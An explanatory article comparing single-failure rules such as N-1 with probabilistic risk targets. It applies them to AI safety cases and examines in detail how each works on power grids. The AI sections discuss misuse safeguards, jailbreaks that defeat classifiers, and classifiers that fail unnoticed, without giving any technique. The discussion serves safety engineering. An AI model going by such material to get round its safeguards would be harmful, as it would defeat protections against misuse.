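# Single-failure rules and probabilistic risk targets for AI safety cases

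## AI safety cases and two standards of safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them for regulators, and since about 2024 researchers and developers have been adapting the format to advanced AI models. A safety case has to define "safe enough", and engineers have two established ways of doing so. A single-failure rule requires the system to stay within set limits after any one listed failure, whatever its probability. The best-known example is the N-1 rule for power grids, where N is the number of components in service. A risk target is a numerical limit on the estimated frequency or expected cost of harm. The choice of standard for AI is still open, and it matters because the two can differ on which of two systems is acceptable.

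### The parts of a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then, regulators had mostly checked compliance with prescribed rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal, and the operator could meet it in whatever way suited the plant but had to show that it had done so. The method spread to Britain's offshore oil and gas industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

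The appeal for AI is that nobody yet knows which rules to prescribe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that the technology changes too fast, and that regulators understand it too poorly, for a fixed checklist to work well. They divide a safety case into four parts and sketch each for an imaginary model:

- The scope states the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. Their model is open to anyone with a free online account, and an AI monitor passes suspected abuse to staff.
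- The objective states what "safe enough" means. They set it at a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.
- The argument is a chain of claims that together imply the objective. Theirs is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, even if it tries.
- The evidence supports the claims. It includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outside red teams, which are testers who play the part of attackers.

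The burden of proof lies with the developer: reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

The effect of safety cases on safety is less certain than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopted them on face validity and that critics have found no robust evidence of their effectiveness. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises much of the AI literature for starting with a finished model and a release to justify, whereas aerospace engineers build the argument from the first design decisions through to the system's retirement.

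### Why the objective needs a standard

Red-team testing can measure how often dangerous requests get past a model's protections, but it cannot determine what rate is tolerable. A rate of zero is not currently achievable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still cannot fully prevent their models from carrying out even well-known and overtly harmful requests.

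In a 2026 post on the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic explains that a filter with a wider "safety margin" gives more assurance against harm but also blocks more harmless requests. A developer can nearly always reduce risk a little by blocking a little more, so it needs a principle for deciding when to stop.

Few developers have published such a principle in terms of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks, and finds that these typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Two companies, xAI and Magic, set numerical thresholds, but these are scores on capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do rather than how much harm to expect from it. There is also no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's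 decision that a risk is acceptable.

Some safety objectives don't specify an absolute level of risk. The maker of a self-driving car may aim to be at least as safe as a human driver, and some AI developers consider only how much risk a new model adds to that from existing models and tools. Such comparisons are only as good as their baselines. British safety regulation instead requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop reducing risk once the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this principle is useful for AI, partly because multiplying probability by harm breaks down when the possible harm is unlimited, even if its probability is negligible. Regulators commonly pair the principle with a maximum risk that no operator may exceed, as Buhl and colleagues note, so someone still has to set that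 maximum.

### Safeguards in one deployment

A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm from an AI system. Suppose a company offers an AI assistant online and fears that someone will use it to help make a weapon. The company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It adds a classifier, a separate model that checks each request and answer and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It also monitors accounts and suspends or bans users who keep making suspicious requests.

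Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build a complete argument around much the same set of safeguards. They add identity checks, which make it hard for banned users to return, and cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer what it should refuse. Real deployments use similar safeguards. In its 2026 account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats as its layers of protection against cyber abuse.

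In engineering, defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing harm. It is usually compared to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use simple arithmetic to show why the idea is attractive. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 0.01 chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, independently of one another, leave a chance of one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, however, the chance is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single good technique. The value of extra layers therefore depends on how far their failures have shared causes.

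Defence in depth does not specify how many layers a system needs or how good each one must be. A developer can use either standard to decide, with different results.

### What each standard measures

To apply a risk target, an analyst usually carries out a probabilistic risk assessment, which lists the ways harm can occur and estimates the probability and consequence of each. If scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* per year and causes harm *cᵢ*, the expected harm per year is the sum of the products *pᵢ* × *cᵢ*. The system passes if that sum is below the limit. Clymer and colleagues use a target of this form, in which the developer must show that the assistant's expected contribution to large-scale harm stays below a threshold *T*, which might be a number of deaths per year or a sum of money. Buhl and colleagues' sketch instead limits the frequency of events above a given size. With a limit of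 one event in ten million years, no developer could confirm by observation that it had met the target, so it would have to rely on a calculation and the assumptions behind it.

Under a single-failure rule, the analyst writes a list of failures instead of calculating such a sum. The analyst then supposes that each failure happens in turn and checks whether what remains stays within the limits. Probability may influence which failures go on the list, but it plays no part after that. On grids, a listed failure is called a contingency, such as the loss of one line or generator. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of the EU's transmission grids, defines the N-1 criterion as the rule that the elements still in operation after a contingency must be able to cope with the new situation "without violating operational security limits".

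A rule that a system must "survive any single failure" still needs numbers, because someone has to define survival. On a power grid, much of that definition comes from physics and equipment. A line can carry only so much current before it overheats, and voltage and frequency must stay within certain ranges. An AI deployment has no comparable physical limit. If one safeguard fails and the others let more dangerous requests through, a person must decide how many are too many.

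In an AI safety case, a developer working to a risk target would estimate the harm the deployment is likely to cause in a year, including harm from safeguard failures, and show that the total is small enough. A developer working to a single-failure rule would remove each safeguard in turn and show that the rest keep harm within a stated limit.

### Two designs that the standards rank differently

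The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not describe a real product. The example depends on the difference between a miss and a failure. Even a working safeguard *misses* some dangerous requests. A safeguard *fails* when it stops working altogether, for instance because an engineer misconfigured a classifier or an attacker found a jailbreak that defeats it every time.

Design A has two independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests. A request gets through only if both miss it, so 1% get through (0.1 × 0.1). Design B has one safeguard, which misses 0.1%. If every dangerous request that gets through carries the same expected harm, B's estimated risk is a tenth of A's when all the safeguards are working.

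| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests that get through, all safeguards working | 1% | 0.1% |
| Dangerous requests that get through, one safeguard failed | 10% | 100% |
| Risk target: at most 0.5% in normal working | Does not pass | Passes |
| Single-failure rule: at most 20% after one failure | Passes | Does not pass |

Under the risk target, the company should deploy B and reject A, while the single-failure rule requires the reverse. Both verdicts follow from the same figures, so the disagreement is not due to measurement error.

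The single-failure verdict depends heavily on the 20% limit. After a failure, Design A still has a layer that blocks 90% of dangerous requests and lets 10% through, so it meets the 20% limit. With a limit of 5%, both designs would fail. The rule separates them only if the limit is at least 10% and below 100%. The company must therefore still decide how much risk to accept after a failure.

The risk comparison is also incomplete because it assumes that no safeguard is ever out of action. Suppose instead that each safeguard is out of action for a fraction *q* of the time, independently of the others, and that dangerous requests arrive at a steady rate. The share getting through is then (0.1 + 0.9*q*)² for A and 0.001 + 0.999*q* for B. The two are equal when *q* is 1/90, or about four days a year. B still has the lower estimated risk if outages total less than that, and A has the lower risk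 if they total more. A sufficiently complete estimate can therefore give the company a reason to add a second layer without a separate rule requiring one. But the company must know *q*, and a new kind of safeguard has little history from which to estimate it.

An average also doesn't show when the harm occurs. With an outage of one day a year, B lets through about 0.37% of dangerous requests over the year, well below A's 1.05%, but nearly three-quarters of B's total gets through on that one day. Whether this is tolerable depends on the threat. Clymer and colleagues point out that an amateur pursuing a large-scale attack may need months of help, which would give the developer time to react, but a month's delay would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone do the damage in a few days. Attackers who discover an outage are also unlikely to keep sending requests at a steady rate, as these figures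 assume.

A single design can meet both standards. If the company put one of A's safeguards in front of B's, and the two were independent, 0.01% of dangerous requests would get through when both worked and at most 10% after either failed, which passes both tests in the table. This design would cost more to run, and the extra filter would block some harmless requests that B alone would have answered.

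### An analogy that needs testing

The N-1 rule comes from power grids, and how well it fits AI is an open question. One similarity is that when a power line trips, its load shifts to the remaining lines, and when a classifier fails, the requests it used to block reach the safeguards behind it. But control room operators can see that a line has tripped, whereas a classifier can degrade gradually or fail on only one kind of request, and its owner may not find out until someone publishes a jailbreak.

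Probabilistic risk targets also come from other fields. Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for advanced AI.

A single-failure rule has to account for faults that weaken more than one safeguard. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A fault in the flagging would also weaken those refusals, so a developer who counted the two as separate safeguards would overestimate its protection.

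## How the N-1 rule works on a power grid

Engineers apply the N-1 rule by simulation. They do so years ahead, when they decide which lines to build, and again in the last days and hours, when they decide which power stations should run. The steps are much the same each time:

1. The engineers list the contingencies that the grid must survive.
2. They take a computer model of the grid as they expect it to be, with its demand, its generation and any lines out for maintenance. They remove one item on the list, calculate the new flows, voltages and frequency, put the item back and remove the next.
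3. They check every result against the limits.
4. If any check fails, they change the plan before anything has gone wrong, for example by running different power stations or switching lines.
5. If an item on the list really does fail, the grid should ride through it. The operator then adjusts the grid until it could survive the next failure too.

In the United States, the planning version of the N-1 test is a standard called TPL-001, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) contains the full current text. Because one disconnection can cause others, planners must also remove from the simulation everything that automatic equipment would disconnect after the first failure, including generators that trip because the voltage is too low and lines that trip because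 they are overloaded. They must repeat the study under changed assumptions, such as higher demand, although they need not fix a problem that appears in only one of these extra cases.

An operator can make some of the changes in step 4 after a failure. The *Methodology for coordinating operational security analysis* (2019), issued for grid operators by ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, distinguishes preventive from curative actions. Operators take preventive actions before any failure. They plan curative actions in advance but take them only after the failure, while the remaining equipment can still tolerate a temporary overload.

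Step 5 takes time. *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards* (Haarla, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2014), written for the EU-funded research project GARPUR, reports a survey of nine European grid operators. Six aimed to return the grid to its earlier state within a set time after a fault, typically 15 minutes. Six said they do not meet the N-1 rule while carrying out remedies, and eight said they do not meet it while switching equipment in or out. A second failure during these periods could therefore cause damage that the rule is supposed to prevent.

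### The rule as a formula

Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Reliability Criteria*, write the rule as a cost minimisation. In slightly simplified notation, the operator chooses preventive actions *a* to

- minimise *C*(*a*), the cost of those actions,
- subject to *G*ₛ(*a*) = 0 in every state *s* where one network element is out,
- and *G*ₛ(*a*, *r*ₛ) = 0 in every state *s* where one generator is out.

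The condition *G*ₛ = 0 is shorthand for saying that the flows in state *s* obey the laws of physics and stay within the operating limits. The term *r*ₛ stands for corrective actions after the failure, such as calling on reserve power stations. It appears only for generators because losing a generator leaves the grid short of power, and the shortfall must be covered before the frequency falls too far. When a line fails, the same power usually takes another route. The operator may not use load shedding in either case, which means deliberately cutting off some electricity users to save the rest of the system.

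Because the formula contains no probabilities, a line that fails every year imposes the same constraint as one that fails once in fifty years. The formula also sets no limit on cost, so the operator looks for the cheapest plan that passes, however expensive it is. It leaves out the cost of corrective actions, so the operator has no reason to weigh an expensive precaution against a cheap corrective action after a failure. The formula imposes no constraint for failures that are not on the list, including most double failures, and if one occurs the operator may have to shed load to prevent a blackout.

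### Two lines to a city

Suppose a city uses 150 megawatts (MW). Two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 MW, connect it to a cheap, distant power station. The city also has its own, expensive station. The figures are illustrative.

With both lines working, the distant station could supply the whole city, and each line would carry 75 MW. But if one line tripped, the other would have to carry 150 MW, which is 50% above its rating, so the plan fails the test. The operator must import only 100 MW, which either line could carry alone, and run the local station for the other 50 MW. This leaves half of the lines' combined 200 MW capacity unused.

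If power costs $30 per megawatt-hour from the distant station and $50 from the local one, this precaution costs the city $1,000 in every hour of high demand, whether or not a line fails. With *n* identical lines, the share of capacity held back is 1/*n*, so a city with five lines would give up only a fifth.

The real limit may be somewhat above or below 100 MW. If each line can carry 120 MW for a quarter of an hour, and the local station can add 20 MW in that time, operators can accept a transfer of 120 MW and rely on this curative action after a line fails. Voltage problems can lower the limit. All nine operators in Haarla and colleagues' survey named overheating as a limiting factor, and six also named fast voltage instability. Only two said overheating was the only limit.

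Suppose one line trips while the two are carrying 100 MW. The city keeps its full supply, as the rule intends, but losing the remaining line would now cut off two-thirds of its power. To satisfy the strict formula again, the operator would have to run the local station for all 150 MW until engineers repaired the line. That would cost $3,000 an hour more than using the distant station for everything. Many operators would be tempted to accept the risk of losing the second line instead.

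### What counts as one failure

The example assumes that the two lines fail separately. If they hang from the same towers, one falling tower could bring down both. An operator that counts the towers as a single element must plan for losing both lines at once, so the permitted transfer drops from 100 MW to zero even though the lines are the same. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on how the operator defines a "single" failure.

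ACER's methodology for the EU sorts contingencies into three classes. The loss of one line, cable, transformer or generating unit is "ordinary", and operators must normally include it in their contingency list. A single fault that removes several elements is "exceptional", such as a fault on a busbar (the conductor in a substation where several lines meet) or the loss of two lines on the same tower. The loss of two independent lines or generators is "out-of-range".

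Probability and cost help decide which contingencies a grid operator tests. The operator adds an exceptional contingency to its list if the location or design of the equipment makes the contingency permanently more likely, or while bad weather or a known defect makes it temporarily more likely. The operator also adds any exceptional contingency whose consequences would be unacceptable under national rules, though it may consider whether the cost of guarding against the contingency is proportionate to the risk. It may drop an ordinary contingency whose consequences would never be unacceptable.

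NERC's standard classifies failures differently, and what counts as surviving one depends on the type of failure and the voltage. It classes a busbar fault as a single contingency. Planners may not rely on load shedding to survive one on equipment above 300 kilovolts (kV), but they may at lower voltages. The loss of two lines on a shared tower is a multiple contingency, for which planners may shed load at any voltage, and they need not plan for it if the lines share towers for a mile or less. Even for the loss of one line, US planners may in limited circumstances plan to shed up to 75 MW of load, provided they first put the proposal through an open process with the people affected.

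The European operators also disagreed about double lines. Seven of the nine said that they considered only single-line faults, one treated a double-line fault as a single failure when the grid was otherwise intact, and two added double-line faults to the list in extreme weather. (The answers add up to ten because they overlap.)

### Weaker and stronger versions

Some operators change how many failures the grid must survive rather than what counts as a failure. Heylen and colleagues report that very remote parts of Norway use N-0, under which the loss of one element may interrupt some customers' supply. Parts of the United Kingdom that need higher security use N-2, which requires the grid to survive the simultaneous loss of two independent elements. N-1-1 is in between, requiring the grid to survive a second failure after the operator has adjusted the system following the first. In the two-line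 example, with no load shedding, these rules give very different limits.

| Version | What the grid must survive | Most the two lines may carry together |
|---|---|---|
| N-0 | Normal operation only | 200 MW |
| N-1 | Loss of either line | 100 MW |
| N-1, shared towers counted as one element | Loss of both lines at once | 0 MW |
| N-1-1 | Loss of one line, then the other after adjustments | 100 MW, cut to 0 MW after the first loss |
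| N-2 | Loss of both lines at once | 0 MW |

In practice, N-1-1 is often less strict than this. One operator in the GARPUR survey accepts a minor loss of load after the second failure, because it is hard to model every adjustment staff might make after the first. NERC's standard permits load shedding when a second line fails after the first, but generally not when the first failure was a generator.

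Most of the nine operators told Haarla and colleagues that they follow N-1 strictly or go beyond it. But in their detailed answers, seven said they sometimes use a weaker or stronger criterion, and one said its system never completely meets the rule. Three apply stricter criteria to places such as major cities and business districts. Six sometimes use N-0, and five of them gave the expense of N-1 as a reason. Two considered N-1 too conservative in general, while another found it too loose and had adopted N-1-1.

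The survey is small and dates from 2014, five years before ACER's methodology, which was meant to make such choices more uniform, so practice may have converged since. But the operators already shared a definition of the rule in 2014, and they still differed over what belonged on the list and what counted as withstanding a failure.

### When the protection equipment fails

Besides the equipment that produces or carries power, a grid has protection equipment, which responds to faults such as short circuits. When lightning strikes a line, a relay detects the abnormal current and signals circuit breakers to open, which isolates the line in a fraction of a second. Protection equipment is the part of a grid most like an AI safeguard, because it exists to stop a problem from spreading and can be broken for some time before anyone finds out.

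If the relay doesn't work, backup equipment has to clear the fault. That takes longer and can disconnect more of the grid, so a lightning strike may disconnect several lines instead of one. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standard TPL-001-5* (2020), an order from the federal commission that approves NERC's standards, reports that NERC warned the industry in 2009 that the failure of a single protection component had caused three significant disturbances in the previous five years. NERC then examined the protection systems at nearly 4,000 buses, the points where lines and other equipment connect, and concluded in 2015 that the risk warranted further action.

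The outcome was a broader version of a test called P5. Planners simulate a short circuit between one conductor and the ground, and suppose that a non-redundant part of the protection fails at the same moment. The standard lists four parts to consider:

- a relay with no alternative that clears faults about as quickly;
- a communications system that the protection needs in order to work properly;
- the substation's direct-current supply, which includes its battery;
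- the control circuit that carries the signal to the breaker.

A second relay does not provide independent protection if it shares a battery with the first. Le and Kidney, two compliance engineers at a regional reliability body, point out in their presentation *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* that losing that power supply can disable all the protection at a substation, including the backup.

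Under P5, a single component can stay without a duplicate if the simulated grid remains stable and within its limits. Again, planners may count on load shedding at 300 kV and below but not above. If the grid fails the test, the planner must write a corrective action plan, which can but need not include duplicating the component. In November 2025, for example, PJM, which operates the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, recommended substation upgrades costing only about $2.4 million to correct P5 violations (PJM, 2025).

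Planners may also leave an unduplicated communications system, direct-current supply or trip coil (the part that releases the breaker) out of the test if a control centre monitors it and would be alerted to a failure. According to Le and Kidney, this is because monitored components showed a risk similar to that of redundant ones. Monitoring shortens the time a failed component is out of action, which is the quantity *q* in the comparison of Designs A and B. The exemption doesn't cover relays or the rest of the control circuit. Parts of that circuit are generally unmonitored, so a fault in them can stay hidden until the next periodic test.

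The limits of the P5 test depend partly on probability. A short circuit across all three conductors of a line, called a three-phase fault, is more severe than one between a single conductor and the ground, but much rarer. If protection fails during a three-phase fault, planners must study the consequences and consider remedies, but they don't have to write a corrective action plan. When NERC submitted the standard in 2018, it defended this exemption with its records of more than 12,000 protection malfunctions since 2011. Of these, 28 involved three-phase faults, and in ten of those a breaker failed to operate. None of the ten led to an event serious enough to require a report. In 2019 FERC objected that NERC had not adequately justified the exemption, and proposed to require a plan wherever a study showed that outages could cascade. After receiving comments, FERC accepted in 2020 that such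 outages were improbable and dropped the proposal.

The records are good evidence that the combination is rare, but weaker evidence that it is harmless. Even if one in four such failures caused a serious disturbance, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no serious disturbances in ten failures.

FERC also declined to add instrument transformers, which measure current and voltage for the relays, to the list of four parts. The grid operator MISO had argued that, by NERC's own account, they were valid single points of failure. A planner can therefore pass P5 without considering every component whose failure would disable the protection.

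The current version, TPL-001-5.1, took effect in July 2023, and planners have had to write corrective action plans for the broader P5 test since July 2025. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* traces the revision now under way to a FERC order on solar farms, batteries and other equipment that connects to the grid through inverters. Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, reported that the new version, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot on 23 July 2026 and was on its way to NERC's board.

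### A test that outsiders can repeat

An engineer running an N-1 test needs a model of the grid, a list of contingencies and a set of limits, but no failure probabilities. Two engineers with the same inputs should get the same result. If the grid fails the test, they can also see which loss overloads which line, so they know where to look for a remedy.

NERC's standard requires planners to record why they selected their contingencies and to send their results to neighbouring planners within 90 days. Other grid organisations with a reliability-related need can obtain the results within 30 days of asking in writing. If a recipient sends documented comments, the planner has 90 days to answer them.

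The N-1 rule does not require probabilities, which is a practical advantage because few operators were using them. In the GARPUR survey, only three of the nine operators combined probabilities with their N-1 analysis, typically by leaving very rare faults off the list, and only one used actual fault statistics. According to Heylen and colleagues, operators are reluctant to abandon N-1 partly because it is easy to use and partly because its past results have been satisfactory.

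An outsider who can repeat the calculation may still dispute its inputs. Under NERC's standard, planners set their own voltage limits and select the contingencies they expect to be most severe, so neighbouring planners could reach different results on similar grids. The test also gives only a pass or a fail. In the two-line example, 100 MW passes and 101 MW fails, although the risk to the city is almost the same.

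## How a probabilistic grid criterion works and what it saves

Under a probabilistic criterion, an operator chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, which is the cost of running the plan plus the average cost of equipment failures under it. Moving from 100 MW to 101 MW in the two-line example changes that total only slightly. Strbac, Kirschen and Moreno (2016) argue in *Reliability Standards for the Operation and Planning of Future Electricity Networks* that a pass/fail rule can understate risk, because a grid that passes can still fail in ways that are not on the list, or overstate it, because operators may be able to deal easily with a failure after it happens.

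### The expected-cost formula

Heylen and colleagues set out the formula alongside their version of N-1. In the same simplified notation, with *L*ₛ for the energy that users lose through load shedding in state *s*, the operator chooses actions to

- minimise *C*(*a*) + Σₛ *π*ₛ × [*R*(*r*ₛ) + *V* × *L*ₛ],
- subject to *G*ₛ(*a*, *r*ₛ, *L*ₛ) = 0 in every state *s* that the operator considers.

*C*(*a*) is still the preventive cost, which the operator pays whether or not anything fails. *R*(*r*ₛ) is the cost of corrective action in state *s*, and *π*ₛ is the probability of that state. *V* is the value of lost load, the estimated cost to users of each unit of electricity not supplied. The operating limits still apply, but the operator may now shed load to stay within them, at a cost of *V* per unit not supplied.

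Suppose the city with two lines imports all 150 MW from the distant station. One line or the other trips four times a year, and the local station takes an hour to start. After a trip the remaining line can carry only 100 MW, so the operator sheds 50 MW for an hour. If the value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the outage costs users $500,000. The local station then runs for ten hours while engineers repair the line, at an extra $1,000 an hour. The chance of a trip in any hour is 4 in 8,760, or about 0.05%. These figures are again illustrative and leave out the chance of losing both lines.

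| Average cost per hour of high demand | Import 100 MW (passes N-1) | Import 150 MW (fails N-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive cost | $1,000 | $0 |
| Expected cost of corrective action | $0 | $5 |
| Expected cost of load shedding | $0 | $228 |
| Total | $1,000 | $233 |

The plan that N-1 forbids costs less than a quarter as much as the one it allows. But in a storm that raised the chance of a trip to 1% an hour, the forbidden plan's expected cost would be $5,100, and the operator should go back to importing 100 MW. The two plans cost the same when a line trips about once every three weeks. An operator using the formula would therefore change the import limit with the weather, whereas the N-1 limit is 100 MW in all conditions.

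The result also depends on load shedding working as planned. If it fails one time in five, and each failure blacks out the whole city for six hours, the expected cost of importing 150 MW rises to about $1,000 an hour and the saving disappears.

### Putting a price on lost supply

The value of lost load is much higher than the price of electricity, because a power cut stops whatever people were using the electricity for. It cannot be observed directly in a market. Baarsma and Hop (2009), in *Pricing power outages in the Netherlands*, point out that customers cannot switch to a more reliable network, so their choices do not show what they would pay for reliability. Researchers therefore use other methods, such as surveys. ACM's *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands*, a report for the Dutch energy regulator, used separate surveys for households, small and medium-sized businesses,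 and large ones.

Ovaere (2016) explains in *Electricity Transmission Reliability Management* that the value of lost load depends on who loses power, where, when and for how long, but analysts usually assume a single constant figure. The decision in the city example isn't very sensitive to that figure, since importing 150 MW remains cheaper in normal weather until it reaches about $44,000 per MWh. Values that high aren't absurd, though. Strbac and colleagues report that disconnecting users under an automatic protection scheme in Britain could cost as much as £30,000 per MWh, and disconnecting a generator £400,000 each time.

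### Meeting a fixed target instead

The formula sets no limit on how often users lose supply, so if outages are cheap compared with preventing them, the plan with the lowest total cost will include many outages. A fixed target sets such a limit, and planners can apply it without putting a price on lost load.

The best-known fixed target is the "one day in ten years" standard, which many North American planners use to decide how much generating capacity they need. For each day of a future year, they estimate the probability that the available power stations will not meet demand. These probabilities must add up to no more than 0.1 days a year. The target covers only shortages of generation, not blackouts that start with a failed power line. It also counts days regardless of the size of the shortage, so a brief shortfall of 10 MW counts as much as a day on which half the region has no power.

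A planner minimising expected cost would instead add capacity until another megawatt cost more than the outages it prevented. If a new megawatt costs $80,000 a year and the value of lost load is $10,000 per MWh, the planner should stop when shortages fall to eight hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts five hours, the one-day-in-ten-years target allows only half an hour a year on average. That level would minimise cost only if lost load were worth $160,000 per MWh. A fixed target therefore implies a value of lost load even when nobody has chosen one.

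EU law connects the two methods. According to ACM, a member state must set a reliability standard before taking measures such as paying power stations to remain available. It must calculate that standard from at least the value of lost load and the cost of building new capacity.

### The GARPUR criterion

The GARPUR project, which surveyed operators about N-1 in 2014, went on to design a criterion that combines cost minimisation with a target. GARPUR's *Final Report Summary* describes its four parts:

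- **Objective.** The operator minimises the total cost to society, including the expected cost of interruptions.
- **Reliability target.** The operator must also keep the probability of unacceptable states below a cap. For example, there might have to be a 99.9% probability of no severe interruption.
- **Discarding.** Nobody can simulate every combination of failures, so the operator may ignore contingencies whose residual risk, meaning their expected cost to users, is below a threshold. The list of contingencies to study grows in a storm and shrinks in good weather.
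- **Relaxation.** If no available plan complies, the operator raises the threshold and ignores more contingencies, starting with those that pose the least risk, until a plan does.

The cap exists because the cheapest plan on average might leave too high a chance of a widespread blackout, or poor supply in a few vulnerable areas. Relaxing the cap weakens this protection just when the grid is in difficulty. N-1 has a similar weakness in practice, since most of the operators in the 2014 survey said they do not meet the rule while recovering from a fault.

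A cap can make a probabilistic criterion more expensive than N-1. Karangelos, Panciatici and Wehenkel (2013), in *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems?*, show this on an imaginary grid with three lines, three power stations and 100 MW of demand. They assume that corrective action fails one time in five, a possibility the N-1 test leaves out. The cheapest plan that passes N-1 costs €2,325 for an hour. It survives any single failure if the power stations then adjust their output. But if one of the lines trips and the adjustment fails, the other two overload and trip too, and users lose 87.5 MW.

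Karangelos and colleagues then rule out any outcome that costs society more than €14,000, a third of the maximum possible. The cheapest plan that meets this condition costs €2,650, or 14% more than under N-1. The cost of the worst outcome falls from €34,250 to €13,500. They report that the expected cost of interruptions also falls, from €14.70 to €9.30. But the probabilities and costs they list for the individual failures give an expected cost of about €17, which would be a small rise. The new plan takes more power from the station that breaks down most often, so a breakdown there costs users more.

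On either figure, the operator pays an extra €325 an hour mainly to avoid rare, severe outcomes, since the average loss was already small. If the cap instead allows a 1% probability of a severe outcome, the N-1 plan is again the cheapest. The choice of cap therefore matters as much as the choice to use probabilities. The example's value of lost load, €300 per MWh, is arbitrary and very low, so readers can infer little about real grids from its costs.

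### Six criteria on two test grids

Heylen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of N-1 with probabilistic alternatives discussed here. They simulated six criteria on two small test grids, one with five nodes and one with 24:

- **N-1** is the ordinary rule, with no load shedding.
- **Modified list** works like N-1, but the list consists of the most probable contingencies, up to a combined probability of 99.7%.
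- **No planned shedding** minimises preventive cost plus the expected cost of corrective action. The operator may not shed load in any state that the plan covers.
- **Unconstrained** is the full expected-cost formula, with load shedding allowed.
- **Total cap** adds a limit on the expected amount of load shedding across the grid.
- **Individual caps** divides that limit among groups of consumers according to their share of demand.

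The researchers represented a year by 72 typical hours, covering different seasons, types of day and times of day. For each hour they found the cheapest plan under each criterion. They tested each plan against a wider range of failures and forecast errors than it had been designed for, which is why users lost some supply even under N-1. The value of lost load came from Norwegian data and differed between households and other users.

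| Criterion | Cost, 5 nodes (N-1 = 100) | Lost supply, 5 nodes (minutes a year) | Cost, 24 nodes (N-1 = 100) | Lost supply, 24 nodes (minutes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | 100 | 0.0046 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Modified list | 87.3 | 0.0077 | 93.0 | 0.29 |
| No planned shedding | 34.6 | 0.0046 | 88.7 | 0.29 |
| Unconstrained | 26.6 | 18.9 | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| Total cap | 33.8 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 9.35 |
| Individual caps | 34.5 | 0.19 | 88.4 | 0.31 |

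Cost here means the total cost of preventive actions, corrective actions and interruptions. Because this covers only the cost of keeping the grid reliable, a 65% saving would reduce an electricity bill by much less than 65%.

The unconstrained criterion was the cheapest on both grids, but users lost far more supply. On the five-node grid, the loss rose from about a quarter of a second a year to 19 minutes. Forbidding planned load shedding kept most of the saving (65 of the 73 points on the five-node grid and 11 of the 19 on the 24-node grid), with no more lost supply than under N-1.

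Heylen and colleagues conclude that the largest savings came from trading preventive against corrective action. The operator could sometimes wait and pay only if something failed, instead of always paying to prepare. This was true on the five-node grid, where the step from the modified list to the third criterion saved 53 points, but not on the 24-node grid. There, the same step saved only four points, while changing the list of contingencies and allowing load shedding each saved seven.

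The modified list was cheaper because it left out some very unlikely failures. On the five-node grid, a few large power stations each had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being out of service, but N-1 required the operator to guard against losing them. Removing such cases is a much smaller reform than adopting the full formula, but on the 24-node grid it achieved more than half of the saving possible without extra outages. Heylen and colleagues caution that changing the list could also raise costs if it added contingencies that N-1 had left out.

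The results for the five-node grid held up under more and less stressed conditions. In the more stressed version, the team raised demand by 5%, made failures and repair times 50% worse and lowered the lines' ratings. The unconstrained criterion then cost 27.9% as much as N-1, and the third criterion cost 37.9% as much. In the less stressed version, the figures were 25.0% and 32.4%.

### How far to trust the savings

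Savings were 73% on one test grid and 19% on another. Heylen and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger grid's greater flexibility, and say that the trends, but not the numbers, should carry over to real systems. Earlier estimates were lower than either figure. Ovaere and Proost (2016), in *Electricity transmission reliability*, cite work led by Heylen that put the gain at 2% on a five-node grid and 6.6% on the 24-node grid. They also cite a separate study that found gains of 0.3% in normal weather and 7.1% in bad weather on a six-node grid. These studies may define the gain differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

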